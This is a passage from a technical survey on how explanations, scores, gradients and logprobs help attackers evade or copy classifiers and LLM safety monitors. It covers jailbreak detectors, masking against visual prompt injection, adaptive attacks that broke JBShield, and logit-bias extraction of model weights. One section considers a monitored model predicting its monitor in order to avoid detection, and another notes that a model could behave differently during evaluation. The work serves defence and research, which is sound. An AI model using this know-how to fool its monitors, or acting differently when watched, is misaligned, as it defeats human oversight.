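Experiments on language models measure how often an attack works on a particular model. For simpler classifiers, such as spam filters, researchers can also calculate how many queries an attacker needs, and how far that number falls when the classifier returns explanations with its verdicts. These calculations don't apply directly to monitors built from language models, but they show which kinds of explanation reveal the most.

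### Finding an input that a filter accepts

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied an attacker who wants to get a message past a filter. The attacker can send any input, but learns only whether the filter accepts or rejects it. The filter is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature xᵢ of the input by a weight wᵢ and rejects the input if the total exceeds a threshold T:

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ > T.

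Changing the message has a cost, since a sales pitch that leaves out the product's name sells less. Lowd and Meek define this cost as

cost(x) = Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢ|,

where z is the message the attacker would ideally send and cᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The attacker wants an accepted input whose cost is close to the lowest possible, and doesn't need to learn the whole rule.

If the features vary continuously, the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost, for any ε above zero. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features and logarithmically with 1/ε, so halving ε adds roughly one query per feature.

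In this case, an attacker needs to change only one feature, and the best choice is the one with the highest ratio of weight to cost, which may not be the most influential. Suppose one feature has a weight of 6 and costs 4 per unit to change, while another has a weight of 2 and costs 1. Lowering the total by 6 takes one unit of change in the first feature, at a cost of 4, or three units in the second, at a cost of 3. An attribution method based on the weights would still rank the first feature higher.

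Some classifiers use yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears. For these, Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. A word with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of other words brings the total almost exactly to the threshold, and such a combination can be extremely hard to find. But if all changes count equally, an attacker who doesn't know which features matter can still use a polynomial number of queries to find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

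Lowd and Meek tested this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated attacker could add or disguise words from one of three lists:

| Filter | Word list | Median queries | Median words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 English words | 261,000 | 23 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 25,000 | 34 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 31 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 English words | 119,000 | 10 |
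| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 10,000 | 12 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 9,000 | 12 |

The shorter lists cut the median number of queries by at least 90%, in exchange for a few more changed words. Random words did as well as common ones, so the saving came from having fewer words to search, not from knowing which words mattered to the filter. (These figures leave out the 16% of runs on the first filter and 28% on the second in which the search never got started.)

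*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the approach to classifiers whose accepted or rejected inputs form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its members. This method also finds an accepted input close to the one the attacker wanted, without reconstructing the boundary.

### Why a gradient reveals more than a label

A label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, while a gradient contains one number for every feature. A linear classifier computes a weighted total of the features, and the gradient of that total is the list of weights, so a single gradient reveals all of them.

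*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this idea to neural networks with one hidden layer. Each of the network's h hidden units is either on or off for a given input. As long as the same units stay on, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient is constant. When one unit switches, the gradient changes by exactly that unit's contribution. The algorithm finds each switch by binary search and recovers the network with on the order of h log h queries, if the units' weights are linearly independent.

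An attacker who sees only the network's numerical output needs at least on the order of dh queries, where d is the number of input features. The network has about dh weights, and each output gives only one number, while each gradient gives d numbers.

Milli and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers to match either the original's outputs alone or both its outputs and gradients. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries or 1,000 output queries. For two larger networks that classify photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries needed by only about tenfold. Averaging the gradient over nearby inputs, which some explanation tools do to produce clearer pictures, gave almost no protection against copying.

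### A classifier with 100 features

Consider a linear classifier with 100 continuous features that rejects an input when the score s = w · x − T is positive.

An attacker who sees only labels can start from a rejected input and find how far each feature must move, on its own, before the verdict changes. Those 100 distances determine the boundary. Each query halves the range in which a distance can lie, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and all 100 distances take 1,000 queries. No strategy can guarantee this precision with fewer, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of distances and no query is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those remaining.

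An attacker who can see scores needs 101 queries, one for the starting input and one for each of the 100 features changed on its own. Each difference in score gives one feature's weight. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that many commercial services returned enough information, such as confidence values, for outsiders to copy linear models efficiently.

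If the reply contains both the score s and its gradient, one query is enough to find w and T. The gradient gives w, and then T = w · x − s.

Finding one accepted input that needs little change takes less information. Suppose that equal-sized changes to any feature count the same and the attacker knows which direction to move each one. With labels, the attacker needs ten queries to find how far the first feature must move to reach the boundary. One query for each other feature then shows whether it would reach the boundary with a smaller change than the best so far, and only the features that do need another ten queries. If the features are tested in random order, about four of the remaining 99 will need the extra queries, for a total of about 150.

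| Each reply contains | Queries to recover the boundary | Queries to find a low-cost accepted input |
|---|---|---|
| A label | 1,000 | about 150 |
| A label and the name of the feature with the largest weight | about 1,000 | 11 |
| A score | 101 | 101 |
| A score and its gradient | 1 | 1 |

Revealing one feature barely helps an attacker copy the classifier, but it cuts the queries needed to find a single accepted input by more than 90%. Most word rankings reduce queries by much less in attacks on language models, where the attacker must still search for replacements.

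Counterfactual explanations can reveal even more, because they give the nearest input that would have received the other verdict, such as the same loan application with a higher income. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove that one counterfactual reveals a linear classifier's whole boundary if distance is measured in a straight line. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, which gives the direction of the weights. If distance is instead the sum of the changes to each feature, the nearest input may differ in only one feature, and their method needs 101 counterfactuals for 100 features. But an attacker who wants only one accepted input needs one counterfactual under either definition, because the explanation supplies that input.

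### What a ranking adds

Many explanation tools return a ranking of features rather than a raw gradient. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rankings help an attacker copy a classifier, using six datasets and five kinds of model. It compared an existing attack, which changes the highest-ranked features in its next queries, with a version that chooses features at random. Using rankings from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input's features, instead of random choices changed the copy's agreement with the target by an average of −0.16 percentage points (95% interval −1.8 to 1.4). Rankings from LIME also gave no overall advantage.

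LIME's explanations contain a second kind of information, the edges of the range in which each feature's value falls. Using these edges raised agreement by up to 41 points. But by default they are just quartiles of the data given to the explanation tool, and attackers who calculated quartiles from their own data did about as well. (With data from only a few of the target's classes, they did about 5 points worse.)

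*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. It finds that many of the studies change the query strategy or another part of the attack when they add the explanation, so their results don't isolate the explanation's effect.

*On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations* (Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations showing which parts of an input matter can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs to evade a classifier. This is compatible with the CUTPURSE result, because copying a classifier requires information about all its features, while getting one input accepted may require information about only a few.

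### A monitor that gives reasons

A monitor could explain a verdict by naming the rule it applied, highlighting a phrase, giving a score or suggesting a version that would pass. Gaikwad (2026) notes in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* that many classifiers now consist of a linear layer on top of a language model's internal values. Even for monitors built this way, recovering the boundary would probably take more queries than the linear example suggests, because someone who sends text can't adjust those values one at a time.

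Most people who receive a monitor's reasons for flagging their messages may be honest. Suppose a monitor checks a million messages, 100 of them hostile. If it catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it flags about 11 honest messages for every hostile one. Those honest senders need to know what to correct or dispute, but an attacker can send many messages to collect more reasons.

Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, argue that giving people reasons for a decision lets them find errors in their data, understand the decision and refute it. They also note that US law requires lenders to give a specific explanation when they refuse someone credit. Counterfactuals can also show a refused applicant what would change the decision. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) weighs this benefit against the risk that someone will use the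 counterfactuals to copy the model. Neither paper measures how much reasons improve the outcome of appeals.

Openness and secrecy conflict most when a monitor flags a message for an unexpected reason. The sender learns little from seeing the harmful phrase highlighted in a plainly harmful message. But when a monitor flags a harmless message because of an odd choice of words, highlighting those words is very useful to an honest sender and also reveals to an attacker a quirk of the monitor that they could not have guessed.

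Zhong and colleagues propose giving true but narrow reasons. If a model refuses anyone with an income below $5,000, the explanation to a 19-year-old might be "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". This is true, since the model refuses everyone who fits that description, but it hides that the rule also covers older people. It could also mislead the applicant into thinking that age mattered. The method protects the model partly by making the reason less useful for an appeal.

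A company can show detailed reasons to its reviewers without showing them to the sender. These reasons are useful only if they are accurate, and *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (2022) warns that explanations produced after the fact can misdescribe a model and often disagree about the same prediction. Leaked explanations can also expose private data. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct a person's private information from an explanation written for that person.

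### Outsiders and monitored models

Gaikwad distinguishes an attacker who must learn how a classifier works from one who already knows. The difference matters when a classifier can send an input for review instead of deciding. If it refers only inputs near its decision boundary, an attacker who knows the boundary can't get a borderline input accepted. But an attacker who is still learning can infer from each referral that the boundary is close.

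Let ε be the share of inputs on which the attacker's copy may be wrong, and d a measure of the classifier's complexity. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the attacker needs about d log(1/ε) queries to learn the boundary when referrals mark it, and up to d/ε when the classifier refers cases at random. For an error of 1%, these are about 7d and up to 100d queries. This gap is a worst case, and it disappears for linear classifiers on some well-behaved data, where the attacker can search equally fast using labels alone.

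An outsider usually starts without knowing how a filter decides, so withholding reasons can slow them down. That protection may not last, since *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) shows that hiding a fixed classifier loses its advantage once people pool their information. Even before then, secrecy isn't always best. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) finds cases where revealing the whole classifier works better than hiding it, and others where partial disclosure is best. In a small example in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), a fully disclosed classifier was right 88.4% of the time, while one that left people uncertain among three possible classifiers was right 99.2% of the time and placed less of a burden on them.

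If a monitored language model can already predict what its monitor reacts to, it needs no test queries, so limiting queries and hiding individual verdicts would do little to stop it. None of these studies tests whether a monitored model can make such predictions, or whether they would help it avoid detection. Li and colleagues' hint experiment suggests that a model might find it especially easy to predict a monitor built from a copy of itself, but Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage on a broader task.

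The accuracy of the predictions would matter more than the number of queries they save. Suppose a model acts only when it predicts that the monitor will miss it, and is right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, the monitor has an 88% chance of catching it at least once in 20 attempts.

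## Defensive uses of the same information

Most attackers have to estimate which tokens influence a model, but its developer has the weights and can compute this for every incoming message. The developer can then flag messages in which some tokens have an unusual influence, or remove those tokens before the model answers. The same measurements can also reduce the computation needed to generate attacks in bulk and train the model to withstand them.

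### Detecting a jailbreak from the first word

Jailbreak text tends to take over the model's attention, so the rest of the prompt should have less influence than usual. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, built a detector on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Add a short instruction before the user's message, telling the model that it is a good assistant.
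2. Divide the model's raw scores for the first token of its reply by a fixed number, called the temperature, and convert them to probabilities.
3. Flag the message if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The added instruction makes the model more confident about its first word on an ordinary message, but should make less difference on a jailbreak. Gradient scores on Vicuna-7B are consistent with this, since the instruction contributed more to the first word on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks. The detector itself needs no gradients because it uses the first-word confidence scores, which the model computes anyway.

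A higher temperature helps with models that are almost certain of their first word whatever the prompt. Suppose the three likeliest tokens have raw scores of 10, 9 and 1 after one message, and 10, 8 and 8 after another. The top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, so the model seems more confident after the second message. With a temperature of 2, they become 0.62 and 0.58, and the order reverses. Raising the temperature lowers the top probability most when the alternatives have similar scores, as the researchers found they typically do after jailbreaks.

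Chen and colleagues tested the detector on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Vicuna and Guanaco. They measured AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random jailbreak as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt (guessing gives 0.5). Against AutoDAN, which writes readable jailbreaks, the detector scored between 0.75 and 0.96. It beat all three baselines (a filter for unnatural text, SmoothLLM, and the gradient-based GradSafe) on five of the six models, though sometimes by as little as 0.01. Against GCG's gibberish suffixes on Vicuna-7B, the text filter did much better than the detector, scoring 0.99 compared with 0.73.

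The new detector added very little running time. A set of harmless prompts took 394 seconds with no defence, 396 with the detector, 405 with GradSafe and 1,568 with SmoothLLM.

However, low confidence isn't a general sign of a jailbreak. Without the added instruction, the AUC on Vicuna-13B was 0.05, meaning AutoDAN's prompts nearly always made the model more confident than harmless ones did. This may be because AutoDAN searches for prompts that make an agreeable opening likely. With the instruction, the AUC rose to 0.94.

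False alarms are a bigger obstacle. At the thresholds the researchers report for AutoDAN, the detector wrongly flagged between 10% and 44% of harmless prompts, depending on the model. On Llama-2-7B, it caught 93% of jailbreaks and flagged 13% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak, the detector would flag about 138 harmless prompts for every jailbreak it caught.

Internal values may contain a more reliable signal. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, compared harmful requests that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B refused with jailbreak versions that worked. In each model, about 20 attention heads contributed less to refusal under attack, and a similar number contributed more. The researchers traced these changes to individual tokens and found that the words of the harmful request affected both groups of heads about equally. The surrounding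 jailbreak text lowered the first group's contribution by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the second's by about as much. The jailbreak text therefore weakened the refusal but also strengthened a signal that a detector could read.

Their detector reads a wider set of such signals in one pass through the model and needs no training. On ten collections of prompts, half of them harmful, its average F1 score with Llama-3-8B was 0.888, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a model trained for this task. With six other models, it scored between 0.75 and 0.86, below WildGuard but well above the scores from those models' own refusals.

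### Masking the tokens responsible

A defender can remove the harmful part of a suspicious input instead of rejecting the whole input. The clearest test of this defense uses pictures. A vision-language model converts a picture into a series of number lists, called image tokens, and processes them along with the words. In visual prompt injection, an attacker changes the pixels so slightly that people see nothing odd, yet the model follows the attacker's instruction.

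Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, set a short run of image tokens to zero in such pictures, trying each position in turn. The attack still worked at most positions, but its success rate collapsed at a few narrow stretches. The attack therefore depended on a small share of the tokens, even though the attacker had altered the whole picture.

Their defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), runs the model to the point where it is about to write its first word. Write h for the hidden state in the last layer at that point and eⱼ for the j-th image token. The score of each token is

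sⱼ = ‖∂‖h‖ / ∂eⱼ‖,

which measures how quickly the length of h changes with small changes in the token. GTM sets the 5% of image tokens with the highest scores to zero, and the model answers from the rest. The score doesn't depend on what the attacker wants the model to write, which a defender wouldn't know.

The table gives attack success rates as percentages. VMA and ImgHijack are two ways of making the pictures. The attacks have goals such as leaking private information or adding a chosen string to the reply.

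| Attack | No defence | GTM |
|---|---|---|
| VMA, Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5 | 0 |
| VMA, Phi-3-Vision | 99.1 | 1.6 |
| VMA, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.6 | 1.3 |
| ImgHijack, chosen string, whole picture altered | 100 | 0–5.5 |
| ImgHijack, chosen string, large moving patch | 48.2 | 13.6 |
| Jailbreak by picture alone | 68.2–97.3 | 0–0.9 |
| Jailbreak by picture and text (UMK) | 98.2 | 24.5 |
| Jailbreak by picture and text (BAP) | 30.9 | 20.9 |

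GTM masks only image tokens, so it makes sense that it did worst when the text was part of the attack. On UMK, CIDER, a rival defence, stopped every attempt.

Against VMA, the strongest baseline was DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to redraw the image. It stopped every attack but garbled text in the images and raised the average time per input from 3.3 to 7.2 seconds. ECSO, which converts the image into text, let through 57% to 76% of the VMA attacks. GTM averaged 3.5 seconds per input and used 8% more memory than the undefended model.

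GTM also reduces the quality of ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues write that the defence causes "virtually no performance degradation", but they report in their appendix that Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, fell from 62.3 to 56.8. On a test of recognising tiny objects, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. GTM masks 5% of every picture, hostile or not, so the loss would affect every user.

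### When the first word would have appeared anyway

A simpler way to score the image tokens is by the gradient of the first output token's log-probability. This requires one backward pass and no knowledge of the rest of the reply, but it is not very informative when the model would have begun with that token anyway.

Suppose a user asks about a photo. The normal reply starts "The photo shows a bridge", and the attacker wants one that starts "The full guide is available at", followed by a link. Both replies begin with "The", and the image tokens that most influence that word may not affect the words that follow, so masking them could leave the attack intact.

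The mathematics shows what goes wrong. Let p be the probability of the first token and z its raw score. Then

∇ log p = (1 − p) × (∇z − the average ∇z of all other tokens),

where the average weights each alternative by its probability. If the model is 99.9% sure of "The", the first factor is 0.001 and the gradient nearly vanishes. That alone would do no harm to the ranking, because the factor is the same for every image token. The trouble is that the second factor concerns only the choice between "The" and other first words, whereas the attack depends on later ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for small changes to the image tokens, this gradient is almost the same on the attacked picture as on the clean one.

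GTM uses the length of the hidden state because the hidden state also affects later words. The researchers prove that this score ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the loss for the attacker's whole target would. But the proof assumes that the change in the hidden state that matters most for later words points along the hidden state itself. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the measured results are better evidence:

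| Test | First-token gradient | GTM's score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack changes the first word | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Attack keeps the first word | 30.9% | 24.5% |
| UltraBreak (71.5% without a defence) | 13.1% | 7.9% |
| JPS (97.7% without a defence) | 31.5% | 20.2% |

GTM's score does better than the simpler score on UltraBreak and JPS, two published jailbreaks that steer how the reply begins. But in the controlled test, keeping the first word reduced the simpler score's protection by 30 points, and GTM recovered only about 6 of them.

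### Explaining a jailbreak that worked

The same problem affects LOCA, the method in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. LOCA starts with a request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. It copies small pieces of the internal values from the refused run into the jailbroken run until the model refuses. The pieces it had to copy are the explanation.

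Each piece is one direction at one token position. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal values down into features that people can try to label by the texts that activate them. LOCA measures how far the jailbroken run's first-token probabilities are from the refused run's. For each possible piece, it estimates the change in this gap as

(gradient along the direction) × (difference between the two runs along the direction).

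It copies the piece with the best estimate, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The estimates use the same linear approximation that GCG uses for token swaps. On Llama-3.1-8B, they had a correlation of 0.81 with the true changes, though they were worse in the earliest layer tested.

In the layers where LOCA worked reliably, it needed an average of about six changes to restore the refusal on Llama-3.1-8B, nine on Gemma-3-27B, ten on Qwen3-8B and twelve on Gemma-2-2B. Two earlier methods, which choose all their changes at once and average the gradient over tokens, usually failed to restore it within 20 changes. LOCA took seven seconds per explanation, while the earlier methods took two.

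In one case, it was enough to strengthen a feature that responds to harmful requests and weaken one that responds to harmless requests for computer code. The jailbreak had apparently made the request resemble a programming task. Explanations from earlier layers were harder to interpret, and one included strengthening a feature associated with harmless questions.

These explanations may not be very specific. LOCA copies values between prompts of different lengths, so it has to pair each token of the jailbreak with a token of the original request. In a control test, random pairing worked as well as the more sensible schemes. The researchers suggest that most tokens in a refused request may carry much the same safety signal. If so, the explanation shows where the jailbreak lost that signal, but not which words of the original request supplied it.

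The refused and jailbroken replies began with the same word in 10% of pairs on Llama and 5.5% on Gemma-2. In those pairs, LOCA has almost no gap to close. In one of the jailbroken replies, the model opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. Most of these pairs came from a few types of jailbreak, so a developer can anticipate them.

LOCA can't currently screen incoming messages because it needs the plain version of each request for comparison. It is more useful for studying jailbreaks that a developer has already collected.

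### When the attacker knows the defence

Tests with ready-made attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. The first-token detector had an AUC of 0.80 against ordinary AutoDAN prompts on Vicuna-7B. The AUC fell to 0.48, about the same as guessing, against an attacker with the model's weights and full knowledge of the detector. When the attacker prepared the prompts on a different model, the AUC was about 0.9.

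GTM held up better. With the smaller of two limits on pixel changes, the best attack by someone who knew the defence succeeded 19.1% of the time, up from 0.9% for an ordinary attack. With the larger limit, the rate rose from zero to 31.8%. The rates of 19.1% and 31.8% were still less than half of those without a defence.

The most thorough test concerns JBShield, a 2025 defence that flags a prompt only if it finds two signals in a model's internal values, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking. Its developers had reported that GCG-based attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 0% of the time, including some aimed at the defence. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked it again with full knowledge of how it works. They succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five configurations, and 53.4% in the most successful one. A second component of JBShield changes the model's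 internal values to restore refusals, but attacks still succeeded up to 30.7% of the time with it in place. Refitting JBShield on different numbers of examples didn't remove the weakness.

They then built a replacement that takes 15 measurements across three layers and five token positions and flags prompts whose measurements form an unusual pattern. When set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it detected all 164 prompts that had beaten JBShield. When set to flag 1%, it detected 81% of them. Their best attack on the replacement succeeded 7% of the time and averaged 515 search steps, compared with 40 against JBShield. If both averages include failed runs, each successful attack took about 74 steps against JBShield and about 7,350 against the replacement.

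That is a large improvement, but it was measured on one model, and the same people designed the defence and the attacks on it. The replacement is also weaker than JBShield on some ordinary jailbreaks. It caught 58% of PAIR's fluent prompts, compared with 77% for JBShield, and 72% of AutoDAN's, compared with 97%.

### Cheaper attacks for training

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns, so that it gives the right output despite them. The model changes as it trains, so old attacks become less effective and the developer has to keep making new ones.

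He et al. measured how much computation adversarial training takes on their film-review classifiers. R2D2, which uses token attacks, needed about 3,750 trillion operations per training step on Llama-3.1-8B. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which alters hidden states instead of tokens, needed 167 trillion. About two thirds of LAT's computation still goes into finding the alterations.

To reduce this, the researchers find the alterations on a smaller copy of the defender's own model. (They call this copy a surrogate, but it is not a stand-in for a closed model.) To make the copy, they score each neuron in the model's feed-forward blocks by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then adding up the absolute values over a sample of texts. They remove the 25% of neurons with the lowest scores. During training, they apply the alterations found on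 the copy to the full model and adjust only a small correction to its hidden states.

| Classifier | Operations per step, LAT | Operations per step, new method | GCG success, LAT | GCG success, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 167 trillion | 140 trillion | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 66 trillion | 39 trillion | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 29 trillion | 20 trillion | 14% | 33% |

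The new method used 29.6% less computation than LAT on average, and its peak memory was 57% to 74% lower. But it left the classifiers considerably easier to attack than LAT did, so a developer with enough computing resources for LAT should prefer it. A third baseline, CAT, alters the input embeddings and needed more computation than LAT. It left the classifiers no more resistant to GCG than the other two methods did, except on Llama and Pythia, where it beat the new method.

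As a control, which many attack studies lack, the researchers removed the same share of Pythia's neurons at random. GCG then succeeded against the trained classifier 95% of the time, compared with 33% when they chose neurons by influence score. Choosing neurons by how differently they activated on two sets of inputs did no better than random removal, with GCG succeeding 97% of the time. Knowing which parts of the model affected the loss therefore made a large difference. But the result was sensitive to how many neurons were removed, since removing half of them raised GCG's success rate to 89% even with the scores.

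The position of the protected tokens also mattered. On Pythia, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token and 26% of the time when it covered the last 20.

### Which side gains more from cheaper predictions

A defender has to act on every input. GTM adds about 0.22 seconds per picture, which is negligible for one user. But if one picture in 10,000 is hostile, the defender spends 37 minutes of computing time for each hostile picture and gives slightly worse answers to the other 9,999. An attacker spends computing time only on their own attempts and can tolerate many failures. If each request has a 7% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who would accept an answer to any of 20 requests has a 77% chance of getting at least one.

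For detection and masking, predictions that took less compute would help a defender slightly more than an attacker with the weights, because the attacker still has to check candidates exactly. But neither would gain much. The first-token detector already adds less than 1% to the running time, and GTM adds 7%. Defenders need fewer false alarms and less damage to ordinary answers, and a faster but less accurate score would increase both.

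Defenders gain more than attackers from explanations of jailbreaks, because an attacker whose prompt works has less need to know why. Yin and colleagues study the problem partly because attackers can find jailbreaks by trial and error, while defenders don't know why those jailbreaks work. LOCA takes seven seconds to explain each jailbreak, so explaining 100,000 would take about eight days on one machine. A trained explainer that predicted the decisive changes could make studies of that size routine.

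Predicting gradients with less compute would help defenders most in adversarial training. The developer has the weights, needs a huge number of attacks and can tolerate many that fail, so predicted gradients suit this work, though the predictor may need refitting as the model trains.

Knowing which tokens control the output helps attackers more than developers mainly when the attacker is an outsider and the model is closed. Each accurate prediction of those tokens can replace a query for the outsider, whereas the developer can look them up directly.

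Attackers and defenders can both compute token influence exactly on an open model, and predicting it with less compute gives neither much of an advantage. It matters more that the defender has to choose a defence first. An attacker who learns what it is can then search for inputs that get past it, as Derya and Sunar did with JBShield.

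## What to publish and which signals to expose

Attackers learn about a model partly from what researchers publish and what providers show their customers. A provider can stop showing a signal, such as token probabilities, at any time, but researchers can't take back a file once others have copied it.

### What each release gives away

As before, K stands for the resources needed to produce information about token influence. Publishing the information saves other attackers those resources, so K roughly measures how much the release helps them. Ciosek and colleagues fitted one of their gradient predictors in only three to four minutes, so publishing it saves an attacker very little. Training an explainer on a closed model's replies, with as much data as Li and colleagues used, would take about 25,000 queries. Those queries cost money and the provider might notice them, so publishing that explainer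 would save an attacker much more.

| Release | Who gains most | What an attacker is spared | What ends its usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finding | Researchers and developers | Discovering that a method works | A general fix, if one exists |
| Code | People who want to repeat or extend the work | Programming | A general fix, if one exists |
| Explainer weights | Auditors and researchers who study the target | Collecting data and training | A large enough change to the target |
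| Predictor fitted to a named model | Anyone who generates attacks on that model in bulk | Fitting | A change of model or objective |
| Attack strings | Attackers without skill, and developers who need test cases | The whole search | Filters or retraining, on hosted models only |
| Live signals | Developers who build on the model | Estimating the same values from replies | The provider's decision to withdraw them |

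Nobody can withdraw a published attack string, but the provider of a closed model can make it useless by updating the model for every customer at once. On an open model, the string keeps working for as long as people run the old version. Withdrawing a live signal stops new leaks, but attackers keep whatever they have already recorded.

Withholding code probably protects less than it used to, because anyone with a clear description of a method can use language models to help write the code, as Ciosek and colleagues did.

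### What researchers have released

Before publishing GCG in 2023, Zou and colleagues told the organisations hosting the closed models in their study about the attack. They then released the method in full. In their ethics statement, they argue that the techniques were simple, resembled earlier ones and could have been developed by any dedicated team. They also argue that handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so the attack would do little extra harm "for the time being".

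Advance notice gave the companies a chance to block particular strings. Zou and colleagues wrote on their project website that they expected some of those strings to stop working, but doubted that anyone knew how to fix the underlying weakness. The website shows only preset examples, which they chose because the replies were vague or indirect enough to do relatively little harm.

The argument that others would soon find the method still applies to most work on token influence, which combines well-known tools. The argument about limited harm is weaker now that many models take actions on their own, a change that Zou and colleagues expected to increase the risks.

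Li and colleagues released the code for their explainers. In their impact statement, they list the benefits as including debugging, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and explanations that non-experts can use. They also describe two risks. People may trust a model's descriptions of itself too much, so the researchers want people to check those descriptions against direct experiments when the stakes are high. A model that understands its own workings better may also become better at deception, for instance by behaving differently during an evaluation than after release.

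The statement doesn't cover outsiders using an explainer to look for jailbreaks. That omission is reasonable for a study of planted hints in exam questions, but an explainer that could find refusal triggers in ordinary prompts would need a broader assessment.

Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that faster attacks can make it easier to search for harmful outputs or bypass safeguards, as well as to test models with permission. They argue that release is justified because the attack objectives already exist and other researchers need to reproduce the work. This is convincing for their method, which only roughly doubles the speed of an attack that anyone with the weights can already run, and whose predictor needs refitting for each use.

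### How token probabilities exposed part of a model

The log-probability, or logprob, of each possible next token is the live signal that has caused providers the most trouble. Many companies have offered logprobs through their APIs, the interfaces customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Some have also offered logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens.

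Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the two together to copy the last layer of closed models. That layer calculates

z = Wg,

where g is a list of h numbers from the layer before, W is a matrix of weights and z contains one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand, so the scores can't vary freely. With three tokens and h = 2, for example, every possible z lies on one plane, and any third list of scores is a combination of two earlier ones that point in different directions. In a real model, new lists stop adding anything after about h of them. An attacker who sees where this happens knows h, the model's width, and can also work out W up to a change of coordinates.

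No major provider showed customers the full list of scores, but logit bias gave them a way to reconstruct it. Suppose the API reports logprobs for the five likeliest tokens. Adding a large bias B to token i pushes it into the top five, where its reported value is zᵢ + B − c. The constant c is the same for every token in that reply. Subtracting B and the value for an unbiased token r, which is z_r − c, leaves

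zᵢ − z_r.

Each query can reveal this difference for four new tokens, because r takes the fifth place. Repeating this for other tokens and prompts gives all the lists the attack needs.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. Finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $200 in queries, and they estimated that copying its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting any weights and deleted the data afterwards. At OpenAI's request, they left GPT-3.5 Turbo's width out of the paper.

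A web post by the same team, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. The researchers thought of the method in 2020 but saw no practical use for it until October 2023. They notified the affected companies in December and gave them the usual 90 days to fix the vulnerability. Google changed its API at the end of that period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic's models weren't vulnerable because the company never offered logit bias.

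### What the fix did to prompt attacks

OpenAI and Google made it harder to use the dangerous combination of logprobs and logit bias. In a forum thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, users report that from early March a bias no longer affected which logprobs OpenAI's API returned, but customers could see the 20 most likely tokens instead of five.

The change was meant to protect weights, but it also took information away from people who write prompt attacks. With logit bias, they could read the probability that the model would open its reply with any given word, however unlikely. Now they can see that probability only if the word is already among the top 20. OpenAI had removed a more direct method in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with "echo", a setting that repeats the customer's own text in the reply. The combination gave the probability of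 text the customer had supplied, which is the number a GCG-style search tries to raise.

Other defences would have taken more away from honest customers. Carlini and colleagues point out that people use logit bias to control what a model writes, so removing it would hurt them, although a list of forbidden tokens could replace some of its uses. Adding noise makes logprobs less useful to everyone. Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt requires the provider to track queries across accounts, since one attacker can open several, and this tracking raises privacy problems. Forbidding the combination is a compromise that makes the attack about ten times as expensive without ruling it out.

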